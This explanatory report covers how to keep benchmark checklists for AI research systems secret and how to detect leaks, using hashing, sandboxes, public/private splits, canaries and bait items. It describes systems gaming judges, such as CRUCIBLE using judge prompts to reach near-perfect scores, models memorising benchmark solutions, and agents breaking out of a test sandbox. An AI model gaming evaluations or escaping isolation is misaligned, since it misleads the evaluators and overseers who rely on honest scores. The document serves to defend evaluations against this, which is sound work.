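A secret checklist in a familiar style, applied by a familiar judge, therefore protects less than one that evaluators supplement with another kind of check. In the ordinary medical run of *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge gave the final answers about 72 per cent and the stronger judge gave them about 28 per cent, although both used the same unfamiliar checklists. The choice of judge can also change which model scores higher. On the science questions at step 600, the ordinary model met 89.5 per cent of the items according to the training judge, and the model trained with half the items dropped met 88.3 per cent. The stronger judge gave them 46.0 and 53.4 per cent, respectively.

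A judge from a different test may still favor the same habits as the training judge. When Wang and colleagues rewarded self-praise while training a model on instructions, its score on a separate test of following instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares two answers, stayed at about 10. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored some of the habits the model had picked up.

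An evaluator should avoid any judge that a competing team used in training. *RuACT* did this by training with one model and testing with another. This isn't enough by itself, because the weak and strong judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study made the same kinds of mistakes, though in different numbers. Changing the judge also leaves the style of the checklist unchanged, and a system that has learned to mention everything will score well on any list of facts, however accurate the judge is.

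The other check therefore has to look at what the list leaves out. People who haven't seen the list could compare a sample of reports side by side, and someone could verify a few random statements from each report, whether or not they match an item. If a system trained on checklists beats its rivals on recall but not in these comparisons, its lead probably comes more from the form of the test than from better research.

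## How can the checklist be kept hidden?

Hiding the checklist prevents a system from raising its score by knowing the items. The system can still learn habits that please judges in general, but these raise its score much less. Keeping the checklist hidden mostly takes routine precautions, such as storing files on separate machines. It gets harder when the system or the judge runs on another company's computers.

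### Who may see what

In this table, "developer" means anyone who can change the system, along with any coding assistant they use. The evaluator retires a checklist when they will no longer test anyone with it.

| | Item authors | Judge operator | Developer | System | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Yes | Yes | Once the system is final | During the run | After retirement |
| Items | Yes | Yes | No | No | After retirement |
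| Weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | After retirement |
| Judge prompt | Yes | Yes | General method only | No | General method; wording after retirement |
| Item verdicts | After grading | Yes | No | No | After retirement |
| Total scores | After grading | Yes | After each permitted run | No | Final scores |

A checklist's weights can reveal a lot even without its items. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 research requests, subtracts up to 500 points for dangerous medical advice and gives at most 20 for a correct fact. A developer who knew only this could raise a system's score by making it very cautious about medicine.

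The judge's prompt needs to stay hidden because a system can use it to filter its own sentences, as CRUCIBLE did. Developers should know what the judge measures, but not the exact wording of its prompt. Dietz and colleagues also suggest grading with several prompts, or with a model withheld from developers. The people who write checklist items should not see any verdicts until grading is over, since they might reword an item that a favoured system keeps missing.

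### Before the run

Suppose a company wants to test its research system on 20 requests, including the one about the Roundup lawsuits. It first finds people outside the development team to write the checklists. TREC has a similar division between its assessors, who are usually NIST contractors, and its participants, who register from outside. Because no one does both jobs, the checklist writers can't put an item into the system's prompt themselves. The two groups can still talk, though, and separating them achieves little if they share a drive that the developers' coding assistant can search.

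When the lists are final, the authors freeze them and publish a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, while changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The evaluator can therefore commit to a checklist without showing it:

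1. Put the requests, items, weights and judge prompt into one file.
2. Add a long random string to the file.
3. Compute the hash and publish it somewhere with a date that the evaluator can't change.
4. When the checklist retires, release the file so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The file includes the random string because checklist items are short and easy to guess. If the evaluator published a plain hash of each item, a developer could hash likely items and look for matches. A match requires the exact wording, but a program can try millions of wordings. With 128 random bits in the file, the developer would also have to guess those bits, which could take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts.

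*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, uses hashes to protect the private part of its data. Morla and colleagues publish a shortened hash for each item, a hash for the whole file, and a description of what the file contains. They argue that this lets outsiders confirm the file's age and composition, and that nobody has swapped it, without seeing an item. But outsiders can't confirm the composition this way, because a hash reveals nothing about the contents. They have to trust the description until someone opens the file. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes can't show whether the items are any good.

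The hash keeps an evaluator from quietly changing the checklist after seeing the reports, for example by dropping an item that a favoured system missed. But the evaluator could still publish hashes of several checklists and later reveal the most convenient one, so each test should have only one hash. The hash is also no evidence that the checklist stayed secret, since the developer may have had a copy all along.

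Meanwhile, the developers work on separate practice requests, where they can see every item and verdict. This keeps the test items out of their daily work, but they still learn the checklist authors' taste. The practice and test requests must also cover different subjects. A practice request about Monsanto's history could easily have Johnson's award on its checklist.

Developers have to freeze the system, including its prompts, tools, settings and model version, before they see the test requests. Otherwise, they could read the Roundup request and add a line about court verdicts to the prompts. Freezing is easy for software that the evaluator can store, but a hosted system can change without notice. Zhong and colleagues tested one OpenAI model under the name o3-deep-research-2025-06-26, which at least identifies a version. They tested Perplexity's system through its production service, which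 the company can update at any time.

### During the run and afterwards

The system should run on a machine that has never held the checklist or the grading files. A separate folder isn't enough, because many research systems can open files and run programs. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, so it is safer to keep these files off neighbouring machines too. These precautions stop the system from reading the checklist directly, but it may still find the source article online or remember it from training.

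After the run, the evaluator copies the reports to a second machine, replaces the systems' names with codes, and only then loads the checklist. The systems have stopped by then, so they can't react to the grading. Messages returned by the grading program can still leak checklist items. If the program crashes and prints "no match for: the court later reduced the award", anyone who reads the error log learns an item.

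The developer then gets one average over all the requests. It reveals much less than verdicts on individual checklist items, but the developer can still use it to choose between versions. When the developer wants to know why a score is low, the evaluator should send them back to the development requests, even though those may not show the same fault.

The evaluator should log each time someone opens the checklist, including who opened it, when and why. If a score suddenly jumps, the log shows who had opened it beforehand. The log can't stop anyone from reading the file, and it won't record whether they photographed the screen or what they remember.

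Finally, the evaluator limits the number of runs. One task at TalentCLEF, a competition for software that analyses jobs and skills, allows unlimited submissions during development but at most three in the test phase. That prevents a developer from working out the checklist by deleting one sentence at a time and seeing whether the score changes. The developer can still report the luckiest of three versions, and a company can get around the limit by having several engineers register separately.

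### Models on other people's computers

Testing a closed research system means sending every request to its provider. The provider can keep the requests, and its developers can read them and work out much of what belongs on the checklists. The same requests can then no longer serve as an unseen test of that provider's next system.

One partial remedy is to send many more requests than the evaluator will grade. In *Auto-Judge*, a collection of reports from TREC's 2025 tests, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) count 122 requests for the RAGTIME task, of which people assessed 16. A provider that doesn't know which requests will be graded would have to prepare for all of them.

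A hosted judge is a bigger problem because it needs the items too. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge for DRAGUN, a TREC task in which systems help readers decide whether a news article is trustworthy. With each report, the judge receives the news article, the complete checklist of questions and short answers, and two other reports with their grades. If a hosted model does this job, its provider gets the whole checklist for a request the first time the model grades a report for it. If the same provider also runs the system under test, one company holds the request, the report and the answers, and the evaluator can no longer rule out that the company will use them.

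Writing the checklist with a hosted model has the same effect, but earlier. The experts who wrote DRACO's checklists drafted each one with a language model, over at least six rounds of conversation. Zhong and colleagues don't name the model, but if it was hosted, its provider would have received most of the items before the test existed.

The safest judge is an open model run on the evaluator's own hardware, because the checklist is never sent to anyone else. Such a model may grade only slightly worse than a closed one. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judges, the open model GPT-OSS-120B did almost as well as GPT-5. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a reasoning benchmark from Meta, used five judges, including the open model Gemma 4 31B. The judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. After correction for these differences in leniency, however, each judge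 alone ranked every model within three places of its rank from all five combined.

But researchers don't always run open models locally. Farzi and colleagues used the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 as judges through Together AI's hosted service. This put no checklist at risk, because their judges graded the reports without one.

Their results also show that withholding the checklist from a hosted judge can make its rankings less reliable. On RAGTIME, the better of the two models ranked the systems much as the official recall scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.69, or about 15 per cent of pairs reversed. On DRAGUN, the better model reached only 0.43, with about 28 per cent reversed, while a simple formula based on keywords and length reached 0.53. A judge without the checklist is therefore a poor substitute on some tasks, though it could be useful as a second opinion.

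Choosing a judge from a different provider at least keeps the checklist items from the company whose system is being tested. This works less well when many systems are compared, because the judge's provider often made one of them. For example, DRACO's main judge is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and one of the systems it grades is Google's Gemini Deep Research.

The remaining option is a contract with the provider. Patel and colleagues kept all 820 of GIM's problems private until they had tested the models in their published results. They used hosted models and judges under agreements that forbid training on the data. A ban on training prohibits the most damaging use of the data but doesn't limit storage, so the contract should also state how soon the provider must delete the data and who may read it before then. It has to cover the judge's replies as well as the prompts, because a judge that explains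 its verdicts often repeats the checklist items. The evaluator usually can't check whether the provider complies.

A local judge is the better choice for a checklist that has to last. The evaluator can estimate the judge's errors by grading a sample by hand, but can't similarly measure what happens to a checklist sent to someone else.

### TREC, TIRA and Auto-Judge

TREC protects its checklist mainly by having teams hand in their reports before the assessors release any items or verdicts, so reading them later can't change those reports. However, the teams run their systems themselves, so they have the requests in advance. Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues (2023), in *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform*, warn that seeing the requests can influence how a team designs its system unless the researchers deliberately never look at them.

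They ask teams to submit their software instead of its output. They use TIRA, a platform from German universities that has handled software submissions since 2012. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015) describes TIRA's early version, in which each team worked on a virtual machine. TIRA copied the machine into a secure environment with no internet access, then gave the copy the test data.

Teams now send TIRA a package containing their program and everything it needs. According to Webis (2023), the research group behind TIRA, a team tests the package on public practice data, uploads it to a private store and locks the version. TIRA then runs the program without internet access and lets it read the test data but not change it. A separate program receives the output and the answer key, and calculates the score. According to TIRA's *Organizing Tasks*, users can't see the messages or results from a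 test set until an administrator releases them by hand.

Fröbe and colleagues also keep every file from an experiment in a repository that records its history. They repeat a warning that every submission to a public leaderboard can leak a little about the test set. While submissions are open, organisers should not publish the systems' output or descriptions, because rivals could combine the best entries without having a new idea.

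This arrangement hides the requests as well as the items, and it can work on a large scale. In 2023, 71 teams submitted 647 runs as software in two language-technology tasks. Teams can still upload extra data with their programs, such as hand-rewritten search queries, so an organiser should check whether those queries come from the test requests. The larger difficulty is that a research system usually needs a large language model, often one that only its provider can run. In 2023, TIRA's cluster had 24 consumer graphics cards, too few to give every team its own large model.

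The TREC Auto-Judge track addresses this with a shared language model inside TIRA that programs can call without reaching the internet. Auto-Judge tests the judges rather than the research systems. Its organisers collect reports from other TREC tracks, and each team's judge predicts how well the systems did without seeing the human assessments. Some of the organisers helped build CRUCIBLE, and in *Insider Knowledge* Dietz and colleagues recommend this kind of blinded platform for sharing test collections.

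*TREC Auto-Judge*, the track proposal by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, schedules the other tracks to collect reports in August, the judge teams to receive them in early September and answer in October, and NIST to release its assessments in early November. TREC's *Call for Participation* for 2026 lists entries for mid-September instead. On either schedule, no language model can have trained on the human assessments, because they are still unpublished when the judge teams answer. A model may still have trained on material about the events behind a request, and Farzi and colleagues add that some requests could come from search logs that model developers have already used.

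The organisers also replace team and system names with codes to make it harder for a team to favour its own reports, although it may still recognise their style. In the TREC Auto-Judge pilot, which ran until the end of January 2026, the reports were behind a password shared by all active TREC members. The organisers kept the human assessments, and teams could only submit predictions and receive scores. Teams can practise on an artificial set with five children's questions and four systems, which is enough to check that a judge runs but too small to tune it on.

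### Fixed collections instead of the live web

A research system that searches the live web can't run in a sandbox without internet access. It also sends parts of the request to search engines and may come across the checklist or its source article. TREC avoids these problems by using a fixed collection of documents, such as NeuCLIR's ten million news articles. Its 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems write answers from documents they retrieve, used the MS MARCO V2.1 collection and received more than 150 submissions (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026).

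Before the test, an evaluator can search a fixed collection of documents for the checklist, the expert's article and any close copies, and remove them, but can't do this for the web. A fixed collection also gives every system the same evidence, so a checklist item is fair if at least one document in the collection supports it.

The collection doesn't control what a model already knows. Fröbe and colleagues mention signs that an earlier MS MARCO dataset had leaked into the language model Flan-T5. When teams run their own systems, as they did for NeuCLIR, the organisers can't see whether a system also consulted the web, so only a sandbox can enforce the rule.

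Testing on a fixed collection leaves out part of the job, such as judging unfamiliar websites or finding yesterday's court ruling. A company whose customers use the live web might therefore run most of its tests on a fixed collection, where it can control leaks, and add a small live test with new requests that it uses only once.

### When one company owns the system and the checklist

All these measures depend on the evaluator and the developer being different people, but companies often write the tests they use to compare themselves with rivals. The best-documented case is DRACO, which the AI search company Perplexity built from its users' requests. Perplexity's own system came first.

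Nine of the ten people on Zhong's team work at Perplexity. The team began with 1,000 difficult requests from September and October 2025. A language model removed personal details and made the requests longer and more specific. After further filtering, the team kept 100. Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the checklists. Perplexity ran this process with The LLM Data Company, which also recruited experts. One expert drafted each checklist and another reviewed it. Perplexity's system then answered the request, and if it scored above 90 per cent, the checklist went back to its author. This happened with about 45 per cent of the tasks. An in-house expert and an AI expert made the final check.

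The average checklist had 39 items. The table gives the scores, in per cent, from three judges.

| System | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, running on Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 50.4 |
| Perplexity, running on Opus 4.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 59.8 | 70.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI, running on o3 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
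| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 46.7 | 58.7 | 31.9 |
| OpenAI, running on o4-mini | 41.9 | 41.7 | 25.3 |

Perplexity kept some separation by bringing in outside experts and having them work in pairs. But its staff also took part in the final review, and Zhong and colleagues don't describe any rule about whether the people who tune Perplexity Deep Research could see the checklists. The company may have had strict rules that the paper doesn't mention, so this isn't evidence of a leak.

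Two of the team's choices should have lowered Perplexity's score. The team picked difficult requests by looking for users who had been unhappy with one of Perplexity's answers, and it sent back checklists on which Perplexity did well but not those on which a rival did well. The second choice also let Perplexity's results influence the checklists. Zhong and colleagues don't say whether the people revising the checklists also read Perplexity's reports. If they did, the reports could have shaped the revised items.

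Other choices may have helped Perplexity. When the language model expanded the requests, it added the kinds of detail that had gone with successful answers on Perplexity. The company can also learn from tens of millions of similar requests from its users. That is a legitimate advantage, but it means that DRACO tests Perplexity on the sort of request it knows best.

The three judges agree on the order of the top four, so Perplexity leads whichever judge is used, but the size of its lead varies. The better Perplexity version beats its closest rival, Claude Opus 4.6, by 10.7 points with Gemini as the judge, but by only 5.4 with Claude. That version of Perplexity's system also runs on Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap could well come from Perplexity's search tools and instructions. But all three judges used the same checklists, so their agreement doesn't show who had seen those checklists.

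The judges may also give higher scores to reports from their own makers' systems. Claude Opus 4.6 beats Gemini Deep Research by 0.8 points when Google's model is the judge, 4.9 when OpenAI's is, and 8.7 when Anthropic's is. Three judges are too few to confirm this, but the pattern is a reason to prefer a judge from a company that isn't in the comparison.

Perplexity has published the checklists, so a new run of DRACO can't settle the question. An outside group could settle it by writing checklists for new requests, half from Perplexity's users and half from elsewhere, and testing the same systems on them. For its next benchmark, Perplexity could state who had access to the checklists and when, and publish a hash of them before the first run.

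### A version for a small team

A team of two or three people can manage most of this with an ordinary computer:

1. One person, who doesn't work on the system, writes 20 test requests with about 12 items each. They keep the file on a drive that nobody else uses and that no coding assistant can open.
2. The same person writes ten practice requests on other subjects and gives the developer those checklists in full.
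3. They add a random string to the test file and email its hash to someone outside the team, which gives it a date.
4. The developer hands over a final, numbered version of the system.
5. The writer runs it from a separate account, grades the reports on another machine with a local model, and checks about 50 verdicts by hand.
6. The developer gets one average. The writer notes the date, version and score in a log, and retires the checklist after three runs.

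Compressed to four bits per parameter, the local model, Gemma 4 31B, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card. Compression may make it a worse judge, so the hand-checked verdicts are important.

Writing the items takes the most time. At the 65 minutes per item that ResearchRubrics took, 240 items would take 260 hours. DRACO's experts wrote the first draft of an entire checklist in 45 to 60 minutes, a rate of 15 to 20 hours for 20 checklists, but they had a language model to help and other experts to review the result. A small team that takes the faster route should also draft with a language model, and run it locally.

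If everyone on the team works on the system, they can exchange checklists with another team in the same position. In either case, the grader probably knows the developer and may hope for a good result. Mixing in reports from an older version or a rival system, and labeling all the reports with codes instead of names, makes it harder for the grader to favor the new version.

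## What should be published, and how can a leak be noticed?

If a checklist is secret, nobody outside the evaluator's team can check it. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing all of ResearchRubrics. Other teams publish one part of a benchmark and hide the rest, which also helps them notice leaks.

### The case for publishing everything

Publishing a checklist lets outsiders correct its mistakes. Suppose the Roundup checklist has the wrong sum for Johnson's award. Every accurate report loses a point, and while the list is secret, only the people who wrote it can find the mistake. Once it is public, a lawyer who followed the case could correct it in minutes. Developers have an even stronger motive to look for mistakes, because a wrong item lowers their own systems' scores. For the public problems in GIM, Patel and colleagues let anyone report an error, an ambiguous problem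 or a suspicious score on the project's website, and they include confirmed corrections in the next release.

Publication also lets other people repeat the grading. They can use a different judge, remove items they consider unfair, or change the weights and see whether the ranking stays the same. Perplexity published DRACO's penalty of up to 500 points for dangerous medical advice, so readers can object to it. If the list were secret, they would have to trust whoever set the weights, who may work for a company that is ranking its own product. Research on leaks also needs public checklists. Dietz and colleagues had NeuCLIR's checklists, so they could measure how much a system gains from knowing them.

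Sharma and colleagues give a more practical reason for releasing all their requests, items and grading code. They wanted to help developers build research assistants that justify their claims better, and even leading research systems satisfied less than 68 per cent of the items on average. Developers who can read the items can see what a system keeps missing, which an average score wouldn't show.

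### The case for a blind test

CRUCIBLE got its near-perfect scores by using the checklist items and the judge's prompts, both of which are available to everyone in a fully public benchmark. Dietz and colleagues warn that a system could do as well by predicting this material as by obtaining it. They recommend blind evaluation. They also recommend varied grading methods, so that a system can't win just by learning to satisfy one judge.

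Publishing a checklist is also irreversible, while an evaluator who keeps one secret can still publish it later. In *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) point out that evaluators can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it. The three researchers keep their test items private and release only a few examples that are not part of the test.

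A published checklist can still teach developers what experts look for, so Sharma and colleagues' reason for publishing holds even if Dietz and colleagues are right. But a high score on a published checklist no longer shows that the system worked out for itself what to include. Someone who wants to teach developers and also test this ability needs at least two sets of requests, one with published checklists and one with hidden checklists.

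Secrecy doesn't keep a test useful forever. Patel and colleagues cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which private test sets did not protect against saturation, the point at which the best systems all score near the maximum.

### What two audits found

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has kept them unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch reported on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. A month later it released a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, as described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

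People had compared models on the faulty version for over a year. Outsiders could do little to find the errors because they couldn't read the problems. Publishing the problems might not have helped much, since a typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Most items on a research checklist are much quicker to check, so outside readers would probably find more of the errors in a published checklist.

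SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, is public. It contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes a set of tests. OpenAI released this selection in August 2024, after engineers had checked the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged.

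The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected many working solutions. These figures aren't comparable with Epoch's 42 per cent, because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model struggled with, where faults are most likely. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16 per cent of the whole set, though there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

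OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original, human-written solutions to some of the problems, so the models had probably seen them in training. If no model could solve any of the 82 faulty problems without remembering the solution, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent. The best score had already reached 80.9 per cent, according to the Chinese edition of the announcement, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026). Much of any further rise could have come from models remembering details that the faulty tests required.

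Publishing SWE-bench Verified did not lead to quick repairs. OpenAI released the benchmark and audited it eighteen months later. But outsiders could check the result. Epoch also reviewed the problems, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that one too and estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken.

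The two benchmarks differ too much for the audits to show whether secrecy or publication leaves more errors. In both cases, though, an organisation found the errors by deliberately looking for them. The owner of a secret checklist can arrange such a check by giving the items and sources to an outside specialist under a confidentiality agreement. The specialist shouldn't see any system's results before finishing, and the owner should publish the number of errors found.

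### A public part, a private part and a reserve

The usual compromise is to divide the requests into three parts before releasing any of them. Developers get the public part, with its full checklists, to practise on. The evaluator keeps the private part hidden and uses it for the reported score. The third part stays unused in reserve and replaces the private part if that leaks. Each checklist has to stay whole within one part, because publishing half of the Roundup checklist would reveal a good deal about the other half.

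Scale AI, the company behind ResearchRubrics, used part of this design in a later benchmark, *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can find and use the right software tools. Each of the 1,000 tasks has a checklist of facts, 4.7 on average, and an agent passes if its answer covers at least 75 per cent of them. The team published half the tasks and withheld the rest.

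| | GIM | MCP-Atlas | NitiBench+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 615 | 500 | 498 |
| Private | 205 | 500 | 500 |
| Reserve | None | None | 672 |
| Main score uses | All 820 | All 1,000 | The 500 private items |
| Public–private gap for models that could not have seen the public part | Known | Not reported | Known |

Training on a benchmark's public items can raise a model's average over all tasks, but not its score on the private items alone. If the training adds 10 percentage points to the public score, the overall average rises by 5 points on a benchmark divided like MCP-Atlas, where half the tasks are public, and by 7.5 points on one divided like GIM, where three quarters are. GIM's first results are safe because they date from before the release. For newer models, the score on GIM's 205 private problems is safer than the overall average but less precise.

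NitiBench+, the Thai legal benchmark, is the only one of the three with a reserve. Akarajaradwong and colleagues drew the public and private parts in the same way, with about equal numbers from each of 17 areas of law, and made sure that no public item shared a question with a private one. The remaining items became the reserve. Securities and finance has only 56 items, and the private part uses at least 29 of them. That leaves at most 27 for the public part and the reserve together, so the reserve can't fully replace the private part in that area. It is better to set the reserve aside first, with the same mix of subjects as the test.

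The reserve also has to be kept from the companies whose models are being tested. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used models from Anthropic to select and extract their items, and used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to grade answers to all 1,670 items. A leak from any of those companies could therefore have included the reserve.

Keeping part of NitiBench+ private also prevents outsiders from repeating its main test, even on the public items. That test ranks models by how well they answer with a search tool, and the team hasn't released the tool or its collection of laws.

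### Measuring the gap

A model that has trained on the public part should score higher on it than on the private part. But one part may be easier, so the gap means little until we know how large it is for models that could not have seen either part.

For NitiBench+, we can work this out from the scores of 13 models that took both parts. On a scale from 0 to 10, in the test with the search tool, the models scored an average of 0.04 points higher on the public part. The gap had a standard deviation of about 0.06 from model to model. Suppose a new model scores 6.9 on the public part and 6.4 on the private part:

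$$\frac{(6.9-6.4)-0.04}{0.06} \approx 7.7$$

The gap is nearly eight standard deviations above the usual one, so it needs an explanation. A gap of 0.12 would be 1.3 standard deviations above and wouldn't be unusual.

An evaluator should still be cautious near the borderline. None of the 13 models scored above 5, and some scored so low that their gaps had little room to vary. The two parts might also differ more in difficulty for a stronger model. Most models on the leaderboard answered each question once, while the 13 models answered three times, so the leaderboard models' gaps are noisier.

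Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose gap on GIM is more than twice its standard error. They measure ability in logits, and their ranking spans about three logits. On the full set, most of their 95 per cent intervals extend about 0.05 logits either way. If the intervals widen in the usual way on smaller sets, the limit for the gap would be about 0.12 logits. The median gap before release was 0.13, so the rule could flag more than half of the models that had never seen the problems. One likely reason the limit is so low is that the calculation treats five judges' grades for the same answer as separate evidence. A limit based on the gaps measured before release would be more realistic, and 95 per cent of those were below about 0.45.

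A small checklist can detect only large leaks. With 20 public and 20 private requests, and recall that varies between requests with a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between a system's public and private recall has a standard error of 6.3 points. If the developer knew a quarter of the public items, public recall would rise by about 10 points, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Comparing the system with a clean one on the same requests removes much of the noise. If the per-request differences between the two systems have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error falls to 3.8, and a 10-point leak would probably be detectable.

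### When the gap misleads

The gaps between public and private scores on MCP-Atlas ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points, and only one model, Kimi K2.5, did better on the private tasks. OpenAI's models had an average gap of 8.4 points, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8. Bandi and colleagues call this pattern a reason for an audit but do not call it evidence of contamination (training on the public tasks).

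Their caution is reasonable. They divided the tasks at random, and for a model that passes 65 per cent of them, chance alone gives the gap between its scores on the two halves a standard deviation of about 3 points. Nearly every model did better on the public half, which is what would happen if that half were easier by chance. That would not explain why the gap was about 3 points larger for OpenAI's models. Those models may have seen the public tasks, or the tasks may have suited them better. Models from one company also tend to share training data and methods, so OpenAI's six models are weaker evidence than six independent models would be. Scores from before the release could have separated these explanations, but the paper gives none.

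A gap can also grow for innocent reasons. If outsiders find errors in the public checklists and the evaluator corrects only those checklists, honest reports will score higher on the public part than before, so the evaluator should measure the usual gap again. Developers are also supposed to practise on the public part, and some of what they learn will help only with the requests in that part. For a research system tuned there, the gap partly measures adaptive overfitting, and it is not a sign of cheating unless the rules forbid such tuning.

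A small gap also doesn't prove that nothing leaked. If both parts leak, both scores rise and the gap can stay the same. Shared sources can have the same effect. The reference answers in NitiBench+ are word-for-word excerpts from court decisions, so a language model trained on those decisions would have an advantage on both parts. An evaluator could look for this by comparing the model's scores on decisions from before and after its training.

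### Marker strings and bait

A marker placed in a file can reveal a leak without any comparison of scores. Akarajaradwong and colleagues put one, known as a canary string, in every file they release so that companies can find the files and leave them out of training data. If the marker is long and random, a model that completes it correctly after seeing the first half has almost certainly trained on a copy of it. A different marker in the private file could reveal a leak of that file too. A model that fails the test may still have trained on the leaked items, because it may not have memorised the marker or someone may have copied the items without it.

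An evaluator can also try to detect leaks by adding a false item to a secret checklist, as mapmakers have added invented streets to catch people who copied their maps. For example, an item could give a false figure for the number of witnesses at the Johnson trial. The item would not count toward the score, and no report written without access to the checklist should contain the figure. However, this would not expose a system like CRUCIBLE, which looks for a source before it writes a sentence. Even if it had the whole checklist, it would find no source for the false figure and leave it out.

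True but trivial facts make better bait. For example, the evaluator could add an item for the courtroom number. A system with the checklist could find and cite the number, while other systems would almost never mention it. If an honest report has an independent 2 per cent chance of including each of five such facts, its chance of including three or more is less than 1 in 10,000. A person should confirm each match, because a lenient judge might credit facts that aren't in the report. The evaluator should also label the bait before publishing the checklist, or readers will mistake it for real requirements.

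Ordinary mistakes in the checklist can also help reveal a leak. If an item has the wrong sum for the award and one report repeats it, the evaluator should check where the sum came from. The report may cite a newspaper that made the same mistake. If the cited source has the right sum, the wrong one likely came from the checklist.

### A second checklist for the same requests

The most direct way to test for a suspected leak is to have another expert write a new checklist for the same requests without seeing the old one. The evaluator then grades the old reports against the new checklist, so no system has to run again. If the old items had leaked to one system, its recall should fall more than the other systems' recall.

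Suppose the suspected system's score falls from 85 per cent on the old list to 60 on the new one, while the average for five clean systems falls from 55 to 51. The new list seems to be about 4 points harder, which leaves 21 points of the suspected system's fall unexplained. The true inflation may be larger, because the two lists will share some important facts and a leaked item can earn credit on both. Voorhees's pilot gives some reason to expect that changing the expert would not by itself move one system so far relative to the others, although her questions were much shorter.

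This test doesn't reveal whether the developer saw the requests in advance and prepared for their subjects, because that preparation helps with both lists. Detecting that preparation requires new requests. Akarajaradwong and colleagues mention GSM1k, a private test in the style of a public arithmetic test, on which several families of models did up to 13 per cent worse. A research benchmark could do the same with new court cases, if they were about as hard as the old ones.

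The log of who opened the checklist and the system's search logs can then strengthen or weaken the suspicion. A small gap that appears just after a developer opened the file deserves more attention than a larger one with no plausible route for a leak, which may be a coincidence.

### What to do with the old scores

Once a leak is confirmed, the evaluator needs to establish when it began and which systems it could have reached. Scores from before that date are still sound, as are later scores of systems that could not have had the information, such as a model that has no web access and has not changed since before the leak. The evaluator should mark the remaining scores as unreliable and leave them visible, with the date and checklist version. Subtracting an estimate of how much the leak raised them would make doubtful scores look precise.

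If only a few items leaked, the evaluator can remove them and recalculate every system's score from the saved verdicts. Rescoring only the suspected system would mean grading it on a different test from the others. Patel and colleagues plan to retire any public problem that models have memorised, recalibrate the rest and rescore the published ranking. Their ability estimates can be calculated from any subset of the problems, so older results remain comparable with newer ones. Plain recall scores don't, because removing easy items lowers every system's score.

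If a whole checklist has leaked, the evaluator also has to remove its requests from the test and replace them with the reserve set. An outside specialist should first check the reserve set for errors, as the case of SWE-bench Pro suggests. The evaluator then runs both sets on several older systems that were not exposed to the leak, to compare the sets' difficulty. If those systems are no longer available, the new scores should start a separate series, because the effect of changing the requests can be mistaken for progress or decline.

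The evaluator can then publish the retired checklist, along with its weights, judge prompts, reports and verdicts. Developers get more practice material, and outsiders can look for errors that secrecy hid. If they find that the Johnson item was wrong, the evaluator can drop it and recalculate the old scores that the leak did not affect.
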